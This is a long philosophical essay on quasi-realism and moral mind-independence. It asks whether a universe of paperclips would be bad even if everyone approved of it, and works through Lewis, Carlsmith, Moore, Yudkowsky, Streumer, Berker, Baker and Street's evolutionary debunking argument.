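In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worries about a generation that could learn to control human nature so well that it decides what all later generations will care about. He calls the people who make these decisions the Conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to influence children, but Lewis thinks that in the past they passed on values they took to be binding on themselves as well, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners regard values as natural phenomena that they can produce as they please. They treat people as a poultry-keeper treats young birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about.

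Lewis thinks the Conditioners would have no basis for their choice. They can't make it out of a sense of duty, because they are deciding whether people should go on having one. He writes that "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Lewis, a moral realist, concluded that people with this power would be tyrants unless they believed in an objective morality that bound both them and their subjects.

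This is a challenge to quasi-realists, who agree with the Conditioners that values are natural states of people and that someone with enough knowledge could change them. They need to explain what, if anything, would be wrong with the Conditioners making everyone love paperclips. In a 2024 essay on Lewis's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who reject moral realism can answer Lewis. If we could make ourselves stop loving joy and beauty and start loving rocks and cruelty, we would refuse, because this would lead us to create a world of rocks and cruelty. Lewis might complain that we would be letting the accused act as judge. But according to Carlsmith, we would be using our *present* love of joy to judge two kinds of love that we might have in the future. We would be confused only if we thought we were consulting some authority beyond ourselves. He adds that even if we could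 make the word "dog" refer to cats from now on, we can still talk sensibly about dogs now.

The quasi-realist treats this case like the paperclip sentence, except that the speaker can now bring about the approval. Clara would refuse to let anyone turn her into an admirer of paperclips if that would lead her to help make them. If nothing could stop the paperclips from being made, she might accept the change for the pleasure it would bring, but she wouldn't think it made the paperclips any better.

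A quasi-realist can also criticise what the Conditioners do to people, apart from the universe that results. Carlsmith distinguishes between changing someone's values and creating someone who has the values we prefer. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. Somebody can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very happy to exist. Carlsmith thinks a person who diverts the boulder does not enslave Bob, who chooses what to do as freely as anyone else. But breaking into Alice's house while she was asleep and altering her brain to make her more like Bob would be quite different. Lewis misses this difference, and according to Carlsmith we influence later generations mostly by affecting which people will exist.

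If the Conditioners rewire people who used to love joy, we can condemn this for violating what those people wanted. But the Conditioners might instead create a population that has admired paperclips from the start and is glad to be alive, and so override nobody's values. They may still have done wrong, for instance to people who already existed and wanted something else, but a quasi-realist who thinks this universe is bad will mostly have to appeal to what it lacks.

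Lewis's argument leaves one problem. Carlsmith admits that people who reject realism have no obvious account of how moral argument differs from conditioning, since on their view neither ends with someone recognising an independent truth. He thinks they can still care about consent, whether people understand what they are getting into, and how the influence works. He would be happy for someone to try to change his values by putting thought experiments to him, but not by adjusting his neurons. He adds that even if there were true values, it would not be acceptable to brainwash everyone into having them. Both points seem right, but they concern how we may treat people. A robust realist can still say that good moral arguments have the further advantage of tending to lead us to the truth.

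### A universe without anybody in it

The paperclip universe might contain no minds. It would then be trivially true that everyone in it approves of it, and equally true that everyone in it disapproves, just as it is trivially true that all the unicorns in London are asleep. If the inhabitants' attitudes determined whether a universe was good, this one would be both good and bad, or perhaps neither.

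An expressivist can have a view about a universe with no attitudes in it, because the attitude that a speaker expresses is her own, and she doesn't have to be in the universe that it is about. People care, for example, about what will happen to forests after their death. An expressivist can therefore take either side in an old dispute about whether a universe without observers could be good.

*The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) describes a dispute between Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore. Sidgwick had written that nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replied by imagining two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, all in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought that it was better for the beautiful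 world to exist, and that it would be right to do what we could to produce it.

Moore later changed his mind. In *Ethics* (1912) he thought nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and by 1942 he had concluded that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. Even in 1903 he thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. Clara, who gives no points for beauty, agrees with the later Moore. On this view, a universe containing only paperclips is worthless because nobody in it experiences anything. But the same is true of a lifeless universe full of waterfalls, so she can't say the paperclips are worse. Someone who thinks they are worse has to agree with the earlier Moore that something can be valuable even if nobody ever sees it. Quasi-realists can hold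 either view, and they will treat the choice between them as a moral one.

Lamb compares Moore's worlds with a famous example that Richard Routley presented in 1973, in which the last man to survive the collapse of the world system kills every living thing he can, painlessly if possible. Routley used the example against the principle that people may do whatever they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man seems to comply with this principle, but Routley thought his actions were wrong.

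If the last man is content with what he is doing, then everyone in his world approves, because he is the only person left. We still disapprove from outside his world, just as we do with the people who approve of kicking dogs. Routley says that the last man acts wrongly "on environmental grounds", but Lamb points out that the example doesn't commit us to thinking that plants and animals are valuable in themselves. We can't object that people will need them, since there will be no more people, but we might be objecting to his destructiveness and not to the loss of the things he destroys. The paperclip sentence is about how things are and not about what anyone does, so Moore's two worlds are a better guide to it than the last man.

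### Fixing "good" to our actual values

So far the quasi-realist seems to have something sensible to say about every kind of approver. But people with quite different theories can also accept the paperclip sentence, some of them very easily.

On plain subjectivism, "bad" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. Streumer says that Hobbes and Hume arguably held views of this kind, and that David Lewis defended one in 1989. A plain subjectivist seems to have to reject the paperclip sentence. If everyone approved of the paperclips, the speaker would too, so the universe would lack this property and would not be bad. Critics accuse expressivists of making this mistake, but it does seem to follow from plain subjectivism, because on that theory "bad" stands for a property that things have or lack depending on the attitudes people would have.

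A simple way to avoid this is to say that "bad" means disapproved of by the speaker *as she actually is*. Then it doesn't matter what she would think if she came to love paperclips. Philosophers call an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every situation we imagine. "Eight" is rigid, but "the number of planets" is not, since there might have been nine planets. If "bad" similarly always picks out what we actually disapprove of, a universe of paperclips is bad in every situation where it exists, including those where everybody approves of it.

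Tying "bad" to our actual attitudes gives the right answer, but subjectivists still have trouble with disagreements like Fred and Susan's. Moore raised this objection in 1912, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. A person who loves paperclips can tie "bad" to *her* actual attitudes, and then she and Clara will both be saying something true. The objection doesn't affect expressivists in the same way, because they can hold, as C. L. Stevenson did, that moral judgments express feelings without reporting them and so can conflict. Moore conceded in 1942 that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon went back to his earlier view and said he couldn't imagine why he had thought of abandoning it.

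Yudkowsky has a more interesting theory, which also specifies what "right" is about. He argues that no change to any physical thing could make it right to kill babies. It would still be wrong if a stone tablet commanded it. He infers that what is right is a logical matter, not a physical one. There is no 6 among the apples on a table, but it is still true that two times three is six. Similarly, he thinks there is a function that ranks outcomes by things like life, consciousness, happiness and friendship, and that ranks life above paperclips. When we ask which outcome is better, we are asking which one this function ranks higher.

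Since people's brains are physical too, no change to them could make a universe of paperclips good. Yudkowsky compares this with mathematical elegance. If someone rewired his brain so that proofs with a lot of vowels gave him the feeling he now gets from elegant ones, his feeling would be about something else, and the same proofs would still be elegant. If someone reprogrammed him to count paperclips, he would be doing what leads to paperclips. He would not have acquired a different opinion about what is right, and what he was doing would not even feel like doing what is right.

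Philosophers have told Yudkowsky that this sounds like rigid designation, but he rejects the label. He doesn't think the sound "fair" has any special power to refer to equal division, and he wouldn't mind if people used it for something else. He cares about the thing he uses the word to talk about.

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agrees with much of this but thinks Yudkowsky assumes, without justification from logic or physics, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thinks that in ethics they come from human biology, or from the nature of relevantly similar beings. A commenter on his post suggests that Yudkowsky could agree, because biology explains why humans care about this function rather than one that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips.

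How we understand the role of biology matters a great deal to the paperclip sentence. If biology only explains why we care about life and consciousness, then a change in human nature would change what we care about, but it wouldn't make paperclips good. If human nature is what *makes* life better than paperclips, then it seems that paperclips would be good if human nature changed enough. Yudkowsky needs to say that biology only explains why we care, and a quasi-realist will agree with him. But then, if someone asks why we should rank outcomes by this function, saying that it is the one we mean by "better" doesn't answer the question.

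In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley make a similar point about people who try to guarantee by definition that only human interests matter. They object that definitions do not justify themselves. We can define an abbreviation however we like, but we already understand the word "value", so someone who defines it is making a claim that others may reject. Likewise, Clara can't refute Hugo by defining "good" so that approval doesn't count. Quasi-realists avoid this problem, since on their view Clara and Hugo can mean the same thing by "good" and disagree about what to favour.

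### Streumer's two communities

Streumer argues that reductive realists can copy the quasi-realist's moves. He starts from plain subjectivism because it seems to make this as hard as possible. He keeps the subjectivist definition of "wrong" and gives a separate account of the longer phrase we use to call something wrong whatever we might have thought of it. In his account, this phrase ascribes the property of being such that the speaker disapproves of doing the thing even in circumstances in which she does not disapprove of it.

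Likewise, someone who says that a universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone approved of it is saying something about her actual attitudes, namely that she is against such a universe even in circumstances where everyone, including her, is in favour of it. Most of us do have this attitude, so the sentence is true. Expressivists think the sentence expresses this attitude, while Streumer's reductive realist thinks it ascribes a property that the universe has because the speaker has the attitude.

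This may look like a trick, because the phrase seems to be about what would be wrong if our opinions changed, while the property seems to be about the speaker's attitudes. Streumer answers that any reductive realist has to accept that a phrase can differ in structure from the property it ascribes, and that students find quasi-realism's interpretations just as odd when they first hear them. To account for disagreement, he lets the property depend on who assesses a judgment, not on who made it. This is less strange than it sounds, because "the property that the reader of this sentence is thinking about" also picks out different properties for different readers. If "bad" works this way, Clara will use her own attitudes to assess someone else's judgment that paperclips are good, and will conclude that it is false.

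Streumer then imagines two communities that are exactly alike except that quasi-realism is true of one and his version of reductive realism is true of the other. If we lived in one of them, it is unclear how we could find out which. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same ones true. If asked whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, people in both would say no, and that it undermines trust. People whose judgments *are* attitudes might act on them more reliably than people whose judgments are beliefs about their attitudes, but the difference would probably be too small to notice, since quasi-realists have to allow that people often fail to do what they think they should. Streumer concludes that it may not matter to philosophy which of the two views is true, and that we could perhaps leave the question to linguists.

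Streumer thinks that robust realists would find the same thing missing from both communities, and he uses a distinction of John MacFarlane's to identify it. Suppose that Clara judges that a universe of paperclips is bad, and an admirer judges that it is good. Clara can't assess both judgments as accurate, and neither can the admirer. Everyone can agree about this. Robust realists also think that Clara's judgment, as assessed by Clara, and the admirer's judgment, as assessed by the admirer, can't both be accurate. According to Streumer, neither quasi-realism nor his version of reductive realism rules out that both are accurate in this sense. But to Clara it will seem to be ruled out, because she can assess the admirer's judgment only from her own point of view.

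A quasi-realist could interpret the robust realist's extra claim as expressing another attitude. Streumer has argued that a quasi-realist who did this with everything robust realists say would end up believing robust realism, although Streumer thinks this would not show that the interpretations were false. Believing robust realism would leave no disagreement with robust realists, and most quasi-realists want to keep one, so there must be some robust realist claims that they do not interpret this way.

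Streumer admits that robust realists might draw a different lesson. If the quasi-realist's moves can rescue even a view on which "wrong" means "disapproved of by me", they may think the moves are faulty. This seems too quick as an objection to quasi-realism as a whole, since subjectivists and expressivists may still differ over other things. But quasi-realists' acceptance of the paperclip sentence is poor evidence that they have recovered what robust realists believe. Plain subjectivists seem to have to reject the sentence unless they adopt a device like Streumer's, and people who give approval as much weight as Hugo does will reject it on moral grounds, but nearly everyone else can accept it.

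Many theories allow us to say that a universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone then approved of it, because we are imagining a change in the attitudes of the people in that universe while our own stay the same. Whether we express our attitudes, report them or use them to fix what our words are about, we will still condemn the paperclips. But an admirer of paperclips who held any of these theories could just as consistently say that a universe of joy and love would be bad even if everyone then approved of it.

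## What makes the paperclip universe bad

Someone who ties the word "bad" to her actual attitudes can say that a universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone approved of it. But if we ask her why it would be bad, she has to answer that she disapproves of it. Most of us would say instead that nothing in such a universe is worth having. Realists give our answer and reject hers, and a quasi-realist who wants to talk as they do must be able to assert one of these sentences and deny the other:

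- The paperclip universe is bad because nothing in it is worth having.
- The paperclip universe is bad because we disapprove of it.

### Why rejecting the conditional is not enough

Berker divides Blackburn's treatment of mind-independence into four steps. First, Blackburn takes "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to be equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, then doing so wouldn't be wrong". Second, he uses his account of conditionals to work out which state of mind this conditional expresses. Third, he uses his account of negation to work out what someone expresses by denying it. Fourth, he treats the conditional and its denial as moral claims and accepts the denial. Berker thinks the mistake is in the first step.

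Two things can vary together even when only one of them explains the other. Berker adapts an example from Michael DePaul (1987). Suppose that we are always required to do whatever produces the most happiness, and that a certain act does so. If the act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But the act is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. Since the conditionals hold in both directions and the explanation in only one, a "because" sentence must mean something more than a conditional.

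Suppose a universe is bad exactly when it contains too little joy, love and understanding. Then if the paperclip universe weren't bad, it would contain more of them. But nobody would explain its lack of joy by saying that it is bad.

Blackburn could make the weaker claim that the "because" sentence *entails* the conditional, so that a quasi-realist who rejects the conditional must also reject the "because" sentence. Berker has three objections. First, quasi-realists promised to explain what people mean when they say that morality depends on us, and the weaker claim doesn't explain it. Second, without an explanation, it is unclear why we should believe in the entailment. Third, the entailment seems to fail when something has more than one sufficient explanation. If a man hits a friend he has promised never to hurt, we might say that this is wrong because he promised and also wrong because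 it hurts, but it would still have been wrong without the promise.

Someone might think the paperclip universe is bad for two separate reasons, that nobody in it is happy and that we disapprove of it. She would agree that it would be bad even if everyone approved of it, since the lack of happiness would be enough. But she would still hold that our disapproval helps to make it bad, which a realist denies. So a quasi-realist who agrees that it would be bad even if everyone approved has not yet denied that its badness depends on us.

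### Grounding and basing

If Berker is right, quasi-realists also have no account of ordinary moral explanations, such as "the act is wrong because it is cruel". He tries to supply one by distinguishing two uses of "because".

A banner is red because it is crimson, and Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died. Philosophers call this relation grounding. It differs from causation, since being crimson doesn't cause the banner to be red. A woman might also dislike a man because he is a habitual liar. Here "because" introduces her reason for disliking him, and philosophers call this relation basing. Grounding and basing are easy to confuse, since in both cases we can say that one thing "depends on" another or that something "makes" it so.

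Expressivists already need the notion of basing, because people have attitudes to things on account of their features. Berker proposes that they use it to explain talk of grounding in morals. He assumes for simplicity that attitudes are based on other mental states, so that the woman bases her dislike on her *belief* that the man lies. Someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain then expresses disapproval of kicking dogs that is based on a belief that it causes them pain. In Berker's slogan, "talk of normative grounding is the expression of attitudinal basing". She is expressing a complex state of mind, made up of the disapproval, the belief and the connection between them, rather than reporting what her disapproval is based on.

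This explains why nobody can coherently say that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, but that it doesn't hurt them. It also lets quasi-realists distinguish partial explanations from full ones. If you said you would return a book on Tuesday, the fact that today is Tuesday is only part of the reason you ought to return it today. Someone who says this approves of your returning the book, and bases her approval partly on her belief that today is Tuesday. The proposal also suits Gibbard's version of expressivism, since people make plans for reasons. Someone who says that packing now is the thing to do because otherwise we will miss the train expresses a plan to pack, based on the belief that we will miss the train if we don't.

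Clara, who judges worlds only by their joy, love and understanding, would say that the paperclip universe is bad because nobody in it feels any joy. On Berker's account, she expresses disapproval of the universe based on her belief that it is joyless. If she instead says it is bad because nothing in it is worth having, her claim is a little harder to explain, since "worth having" is itself evaluative. Berker allows that people can base one attitude on another, as when someone says that kicking dogs is wrong because it leads to bad outcomes. So Clara can base her disapproval on her attitude to what the universe contains. But this attitude has to be more than a lack of approval, since someone who has never thought about paperclips also lacks approval of them. She needs something like a settled indifference to them, and explaining negative judgments of this kind is a familiar difficulty for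 expressivists.

Someone who says that the paperclip universe is bad because we disapprove of it expresses disapproval based on a belief that we disapprove. Clara isn't in this state, but a conformist might be. He feels nothing when he imagines the paperclips, and disapproves only when he learns that other people do. Clara can criticise him as Blackburn criticises people who wait to hear what others think before objecting to cruelty. She doesn't have to imagine a world in which opinion has changed, because she objects to the conformist's present basis for disapproving. She can also criticise someone who disapproves on both her basis and the conformist's, and so thinks that the universe is bad in two ways.

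A critic might concede that joylessness makes the universe bad, but insist that it does so only because we love joy. Berker discusses a parallel claim, that kicking dogs is wrong because of the pain, and that this is so because we love dogs. On his account, the claim expresses a state in which a person disapproves of kicking dogs because of the pain, and disapproves for that reason because she believes that we love dogs. A quasi-realist can say that she isn't in this state. Clara doesn't check whether human beings love joy before she counts its absence against a universe. But not being in a state is different from denying the claim that expresses it. Berker says that quasi-realists still need an account of what it is to deny a "because" sentence, but he doesn't supply one.

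### When the basis is not the explanation

People can base an attitude on something without thinking that it makes the attitude correct. A child might disapprove of the paperclip universe because a teacher she trusts told her it was bad. She doesn't think that the teacher's opinion *makes* it bad, but Berker's account seems to imply that she does. He suggests that only some kinds of basing should count, perhaps those that don't involve testimony or inference, or else that the relevant moral attitudes can't rest on testimony at all.

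Baker (2021) argues in *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing* that ordinary moral reasoning raises the same problem. We usually accept a principle such as "It is wrong to treat people as mere means" because it would explain why lying, theft and murder are wrong, which we already believed. So our disapproval of treating people as mere means is partly based on our disapproval of lying. On Berker's account, we should then say that treating people as mere means is wrong because lying is wrong, which gets the explanation backwards.

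People also reason this way about imaginary universes. A philosopher might start out sure that the paperclip universe is bad, and conclude that any universe without experience is bad because this would explain her verdict. Berker's account implies that she should now say that universes without experience are bad because the paperclip universe is. Excluding all inference from the account wouldn't help much, because it would also exclude someone who starts with the general principle and infers that the paperclip universe is bad, and that inference does follow the order of explanation. Berker would have to pick out this second kind of basing without relying on the notion of what makes things bad, which is what he is trying to explain.

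### Disapproving of the universe because it is bad

Berker thinks his proposal has another serious problem. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether pious acts are pious because the gods love them, or the gods love them because they are pious. If we ask a parallel question about the paperclip universe, a realist will say that we disapprove of it because it is bad. This "because" expresses basing, since it gives our reason for disapproving.

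If people base their attitudes on mental states, "I disapprove of the paperclip universe because it is bad" is short for "I disapprove of it because I believe that it is bad". But according to expressivists like Blackburn, to believe that it is bad *is* to disapprove of it. So the speaker would be saying that she disapproves of the universe because she disapproves of it, which clearly isn't what she means. Realists avoid the problem because they think that believing that something is bad and disapproving of it are separate states, so a person can base one on the other.

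One response is that people base their attitudes on propositions, not mental states. But it isn't clear that expressivists can make sense of the proposition that the universe is bad, and if they replace it with the proposition that the speaker disapproves, they face the original problem again. Freitag's *Reasons and 'because'* also argues, on other grounds, that reasons are mental states.

Another response is that the speaker expresses a belief *that* she disapproves, and bases this belief on her disapproval. Berker replies with the example of a man who sincerely says that he disapproves of kicking dogs because it is wrong, when he really disapproves because he wants to please his wife, who likes dogs. He is mistaken about why he disapproves. The suggested reading is about why he *believes* that he disapproves, so it can't explain his mistake.

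Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that a quasi-realist should never say that she disapproves of something because it is wrong, and should instead mention the features that she thinks make it wrong. Clara could easily follow this advice and say that she disapproves of the paperclip universe because it is joyless. Berker finds it odd that we could base surprise on an act's wrongness, and disapproval on its bad outcomes, but never disapproval on its wrongness. His main reply is that we understand "I disapprove of it because it is wrong" even if nobody ought to say it. Quasi-realists still have to explain what it would mean, and they can't explain it as "I disapprove because I disapprove."

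Sinclair (2012) takes another approach in *Expressivist Explanations*, arguing that expressivists can account for explanations that use moral words by treating them as program explanations, a kind that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described. When we say that a vase broke because it was fragile, we don't describe the molecular structure that caused the break, but we imply that there was one. "We disapprove of the universe because it is bad" might similarly mean that the universe has some feature that makes it bad and that led us to disapprove. This avoids the circle, since the joylessness now causes the disapproval. But it explains what caused our disapproval, and Berker asked about our reason for it. It also uses the phrase "makes it bad", so the quasi-realist still needs an account of grounding.

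### Explaining without grounding

Deflationists begin by asking what we use the word "true" to do, not what property it stands for. Baker thinks expressivists could likewise ask what we use explanations to do, and shouldn't begin by looking for a relation that "because" stands for.

Baker begins with commands such as "Donate blood, because reserves are low". Grounding is a relation between facts, and a command doesn't state a fact, so this "because" can't express grounding. Baker suggests that such explanations imply a more general command, in this case perhaps to donate blood whenever reserves are low. Likewise, "Lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means" conveys a short argument. Lying treats people as mere means, any act that does so is wrong, and therefore lying is wrong. If expressivists can solve the Frege-Geach problem, they can explain this argument and need no separate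 account of "because".

The obvious objection is that a valid argument needn't explain anything. Baker answers with an example from Marc Lange's work on mathematics. If we type a row, column or diagonal of a calculator's number pad forwards and then backwards, we get a number such as 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen of these numbers, and all are divisible by 37. We can prove this by dividing each one, but the result still looks like a coincidence. A better proof starts from the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The whole number is then 111111*a* + 12210*d*, which equals 1221(91*a* + 10*d*), and 1221 is 37 × 33. Both proofs are valid, but only the second explains the result, because it derives one common feature from another. Baker thinks we want the same from moral explanations. General principles help us agree about new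 cases, which matters if the point of moral language is coordination.

On this view, "The paperclip universe is bad because nobody in it feels any joy" implies that joyless universes are bad, and "It is bad because we disapprove of it" implies that whatever we disapprove of is bad. Clara will probably reject the second principle, but someone could accept it just because she thinks we are good judges. If she were right, the principle would be accurate, and the quasi-realist would have to explain why our disapproval still isn't what makes the universe bad.

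Baker considers a similar sentence, "Lying is wrong because my mother told me it's wrong". It sounds like evidence rather than an explanation, and Baker says this is because it adds little to our moral understanding, which is the ability to judge new cases without an expert's help and to teach others to do so. The mother may not have said anything about the new cases, and people who don't know her can't work out what she would say. "We disapprove of it" has the same faults, because it doesn't help with things we haven't considered yet, or help anyone who doesn't share our reactions. This explains quite well why the sentence sounds wrong. But a realist thinks it is false, not just unhelpful, to say that our disapproval makes the universe bad.

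The difference matters when two principles cover the same cases. William Paley, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that the right acts are necessarily both the ones that God commands and the ones that maximise happiness. Both principles could contribute to moral understanding, so it is hard to see how Baker can say which explains the other. Baker replies that the two claims alone may not settle this and that ordinary moral talk doesn't require an answer. Paley himself goes further, explaining our obligations by the rewards and punishments that God attaches to his commands. But suppose someone holds only that a universe is bad exactly when it is joyless, and exactly when fully reflective human beings would disapprove of it. Realists and subjectivists would disagree about which of these makes it bad. On Baker's view, this person's theory may not contain an answer, and a realist could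 reasonably see that as a loss.

Baker also accepts the consequence that moral properties, because they are only quasi-real, neither ground other properties nor have grounds themselves, whereas real properties do at least one of these. Baker presents this as an advantage, because it clearly distinguishes quasi-realists from realists, who otherwise agree on so many sentences. But it also means that the paperclip universe's joylessness doesn't ground its badness in the way that a banner's being crimson grounds its being red.

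Berker has argued elsewhere that moral philosophers and metaphysicians are talking about the same grounding relation, and that many central claims in ethics are therefore also claims in metaethics. If so, quasi-realists would find it harder to treat "The universe is bad because it is joyless" as a purely moral claim, which the internal reading requires them to do. In *Does the Unity of Grounding Matter?*, Akhlaghi denies that a single grounding relation would have any significant implications for how ethics relates to metaethics.

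### Feelings that pick out what is bad

Sentimentalists, who think that moral truths are closely connected with our emotions, face a similar question about "because". In *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, Dohrn (2018) wants to explain why we treat our feelings as a guide to moral truth but don't think that moral truth would change if our feelings did. Even children seem to think this way. According to Neil Levy, whom Dohrn quotes, children are likely to say that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher permits it.

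Dohrn contrasts wrongness with sweetness. If our taste were different, brownies wouldn't be sweet, but we don't accept that torturing people for pleasure might be fine if our sentiments were different. Blackburn explains this by saying that pain, not our reaction, makes it wrong to kick dogs. Dohrn objects that a pastry cook could equally say that sugar, not our reaction, makes brownies sweet. Sweetness still depends on our taste, so Blackburn needs to explain why wrongness doesn't depend on our sentiments.

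Dohrn borrows an answer from Stephen Yablo, who distinguishes properties that depend on our responses from properties that our responses only enable us to pick out. Yablo's example is being oval. Oval things share a complicated geometrical structure that a mathematician would have no particular reason to single out, and we notice it because these things look egg-shaped to us. If our eyesight changed and eggs looked square, they would still be oval, because the word stands for the structure that we actually pick out, and that structure doesn't include anything about us. Dohrn thinks moral words work the same way. Our feelings lead us to group together features of the world that would otherwise have nothing interesting in common, and these features make things wrong, whatever anyone feels.

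On this view, the paperclip universe is bad because it is joyless, and it would still be bad if we came to love it, although our feelings explain why we group joylessness with cruelty. Dohrn takes this to be compatible with a robust moral realism, but his claim that moral properties don't depend on our reactions assumes that dependence is counterfactual covariation, which Berker rejects. Dohrn can add that our reactions aren't among the features that make things wrong. But they still determine which features our moral words stand for, and beings who loved paperclips would group things differently. Dohrn says that someone without our sentiments could learn which acts are wrong, and even be motivated to avoid them, but only by relying on our way of grouping them. This is convincing about "oval", since someone who doesn't group shapes as we do isn't making a mistake, but a robust realist thinks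 that someone who sees nothing bad about a universe of paperclips is making one.

Dohrn isn't an expressivist, but a quasi-realist can agree with Dohrn that our feelings explain which features we care about without being what makes those features matter. The quasi-realist then has the same reasons as the realist for condemning the paperclip universe. If asked why it is bad, both will talk about what is missing from it, not about their own disapproval.

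But the quasi-realist has only a substitute for the realist's account of how those reasons make it bad. According to the realist, the joylessness makes the universe bad, and this explains why Clara is right to disapprove on that basis. Berker and Baker explain Clara's use of "because" by either the basis of her attitude or the general principle she relies on. These accounts apply equally to an admirer who says that the universe is good because it is full of paperclips, since his approval also has a basis and follows from a principle. Clara can say that paperclips don't make a universe good, but on both accounts she is expressing another of her attitudes.

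The substitute is good enough for most purposes, because someone who asks what is wrong with the paperclip universe learns nothing more about it from being told that its joylessness *grounds* its badness. The difference matters more to someone who asks why joylessness should count against a universe at all. Clara can answer only by appealing to other things she cares about, while the realist can say it is a fact that joylessness counts, although this won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

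## Ann and Ben: moral standards shaped by evolution

Clara counts joylessness against a universe because she cares about joy, and evolution probably helped make her care about it. Moral thinking seems to have helped our ancestors cooperate, and natural selection favoured some moral beliefs over others. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, give the example of the belief that incest is wrong, which probably spread because it motivated people to avoid incest, not because it accurately described a moral fact. They add that evolution explains only the general tendencies of a population. To explain why a particular person has a particular belief, we also need facts about her psychology and culture, but moral facts probably play no part in that explanation either.

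Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this is a serious problem for realists who think we know some moral truths. In *Mind-Independence without the Mystery* (2011), she argued that quasi-realists have the same problem, because their view is designed to let them say the same things as realists.

### Street's argument

Street imagines two people, Ann and Ben, who have different moral standards but agree that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Quasi-realists can explain this agreement. In Blackburn's version, Ben is soft-hearted and thinks it would be wrong to kick dogs even if we thought it was right. Ann comes from a less sentimental culture and thinks it would be all right to kick them even if we thought it was wrong. Each can then say, more generally, that some things are right or wrong whatever we think.

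Street lets quasi-realists have this explanation and argues as follows:

1. Quasi-realists accept that there are moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes.
2. They also take a scientific view of human beings, so they accept that evolution has had a great influence on our moral judgments.
3. Either this influence tended to push our judgments towards the independent truth, or it pushed them away from the truth or in directions that had nothing to do with it.
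4. Quasi-realists have no account of why evolution would have pushed us towards the truth. Our ancestors benefited from having values that kept them alive and helped them raise children, whether or not those values were correct.
5. So we are probably hopeless at recognising the independent moral truth.

Street thinks we should avoid this sceptical conclusion by giving up the claim that moral truth is independent of all our attitudes. Sinclair and Chamberlain call this kind of argument a conditional debunking argument, which philosophers use against a theory by showing that anyone who accepted the theory would have to be a sceptic.

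It doesn't help a quasi-realist to point out that, on the internal reading, this claim is itself a moral claim. Someone whose moral views include the claim that wrongness doesn't depend on us should still want to know whether she is any good at telling what is wrong.

A more promising reply is that we can correct our values by thinking about them, relying on some while we examine others. Philosophers often compare this to Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea and can replace a plank only while standing on others. Street answers that if our values were badly mistaken to begin with, making them more coherent will leave them badly mistaken. For example, a population that began by loving paperclips might spend centuries settling whether the size of paperclips matters more than their number, without ever suspecting that joy matters.

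### Logs and survival

Evolution also shaped our eyesight, and we can't check our eyesight without relying on our senses. If Street's argument worked, it might seem to show that we are very bad at recognising logs. She replies that the evolutionary explanation of how we see medium-sized objects is different. Creatures that failed to notice logs bumped into them and got hurt, so noticing logs was useful because there were logs to bump into. As evidence for this, we can cite our own experience of tripping over logs.

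We can also explain why people value staying alive, since creatures that valued it left more descendants. But this explanation works equally well whether or not survival is worth valuing, so it gives us no reason to think that evolution made us value the right thing.

As Blackburn points out, Street admits that her explanation of perception relies on beliefs we already hold about objects. Pointing to a log that someone tripped over won't persuade a sceptic who doubts that there are any logs. If we can rely on some of our beliefs about objects to show that we are good at recognising objects, we should be able to rely on some of our moral beliefs to show that we are good at recognising moral truths. Sinclair and Chamberlain agree. We explain why people's eyes are reliable by describing rods and cones that respond to the things in front of them, and we know about rods and cones only through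 observation. So nobody can explain why our empirical beliefs as a whole are reliable without assuming some of them.

This justifies using moral premises to defend our moral judgment, but it doesn't remove the contrast Street draws. If there had been no log in our path, we would not have seen one, but if survival had not been valuable, evolution would still have made us value it.

### Blackburn's reply

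According to Blackburn, Ann and Ben agree only on a pattern of sentence, "This would have been wrong even if we had not believed that it was", which they complete in different ways. Similarly, two people can agree that John said something true at breakfast when one is thinking of his remark about the weather and the other of his remark about the trains. But Street speaks of "the independent normative truth as such" as if it were a single thing that Ann and Ben were both trying to find, and that creatures with a history like ours could find only by luck. Blackburn calls belief in such a thing Cartesian realism, after Descartes, who imagined a demon deceiving him about everything.

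Blackburn compares Street's argument to an old argument about perception. Because our eyes sometimes deceive us, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, some philosophers inferred that the world might be nothing like the way it looks. Most philosophers now reject this inference. Similarly, Blackburn thinks that someone can admit she might be wrong about kicking dogs without admitting that everything she values might be worthless. Ordinary people don't usually say that everything they value might be worthless, so quasi-realists don't have to say it either.

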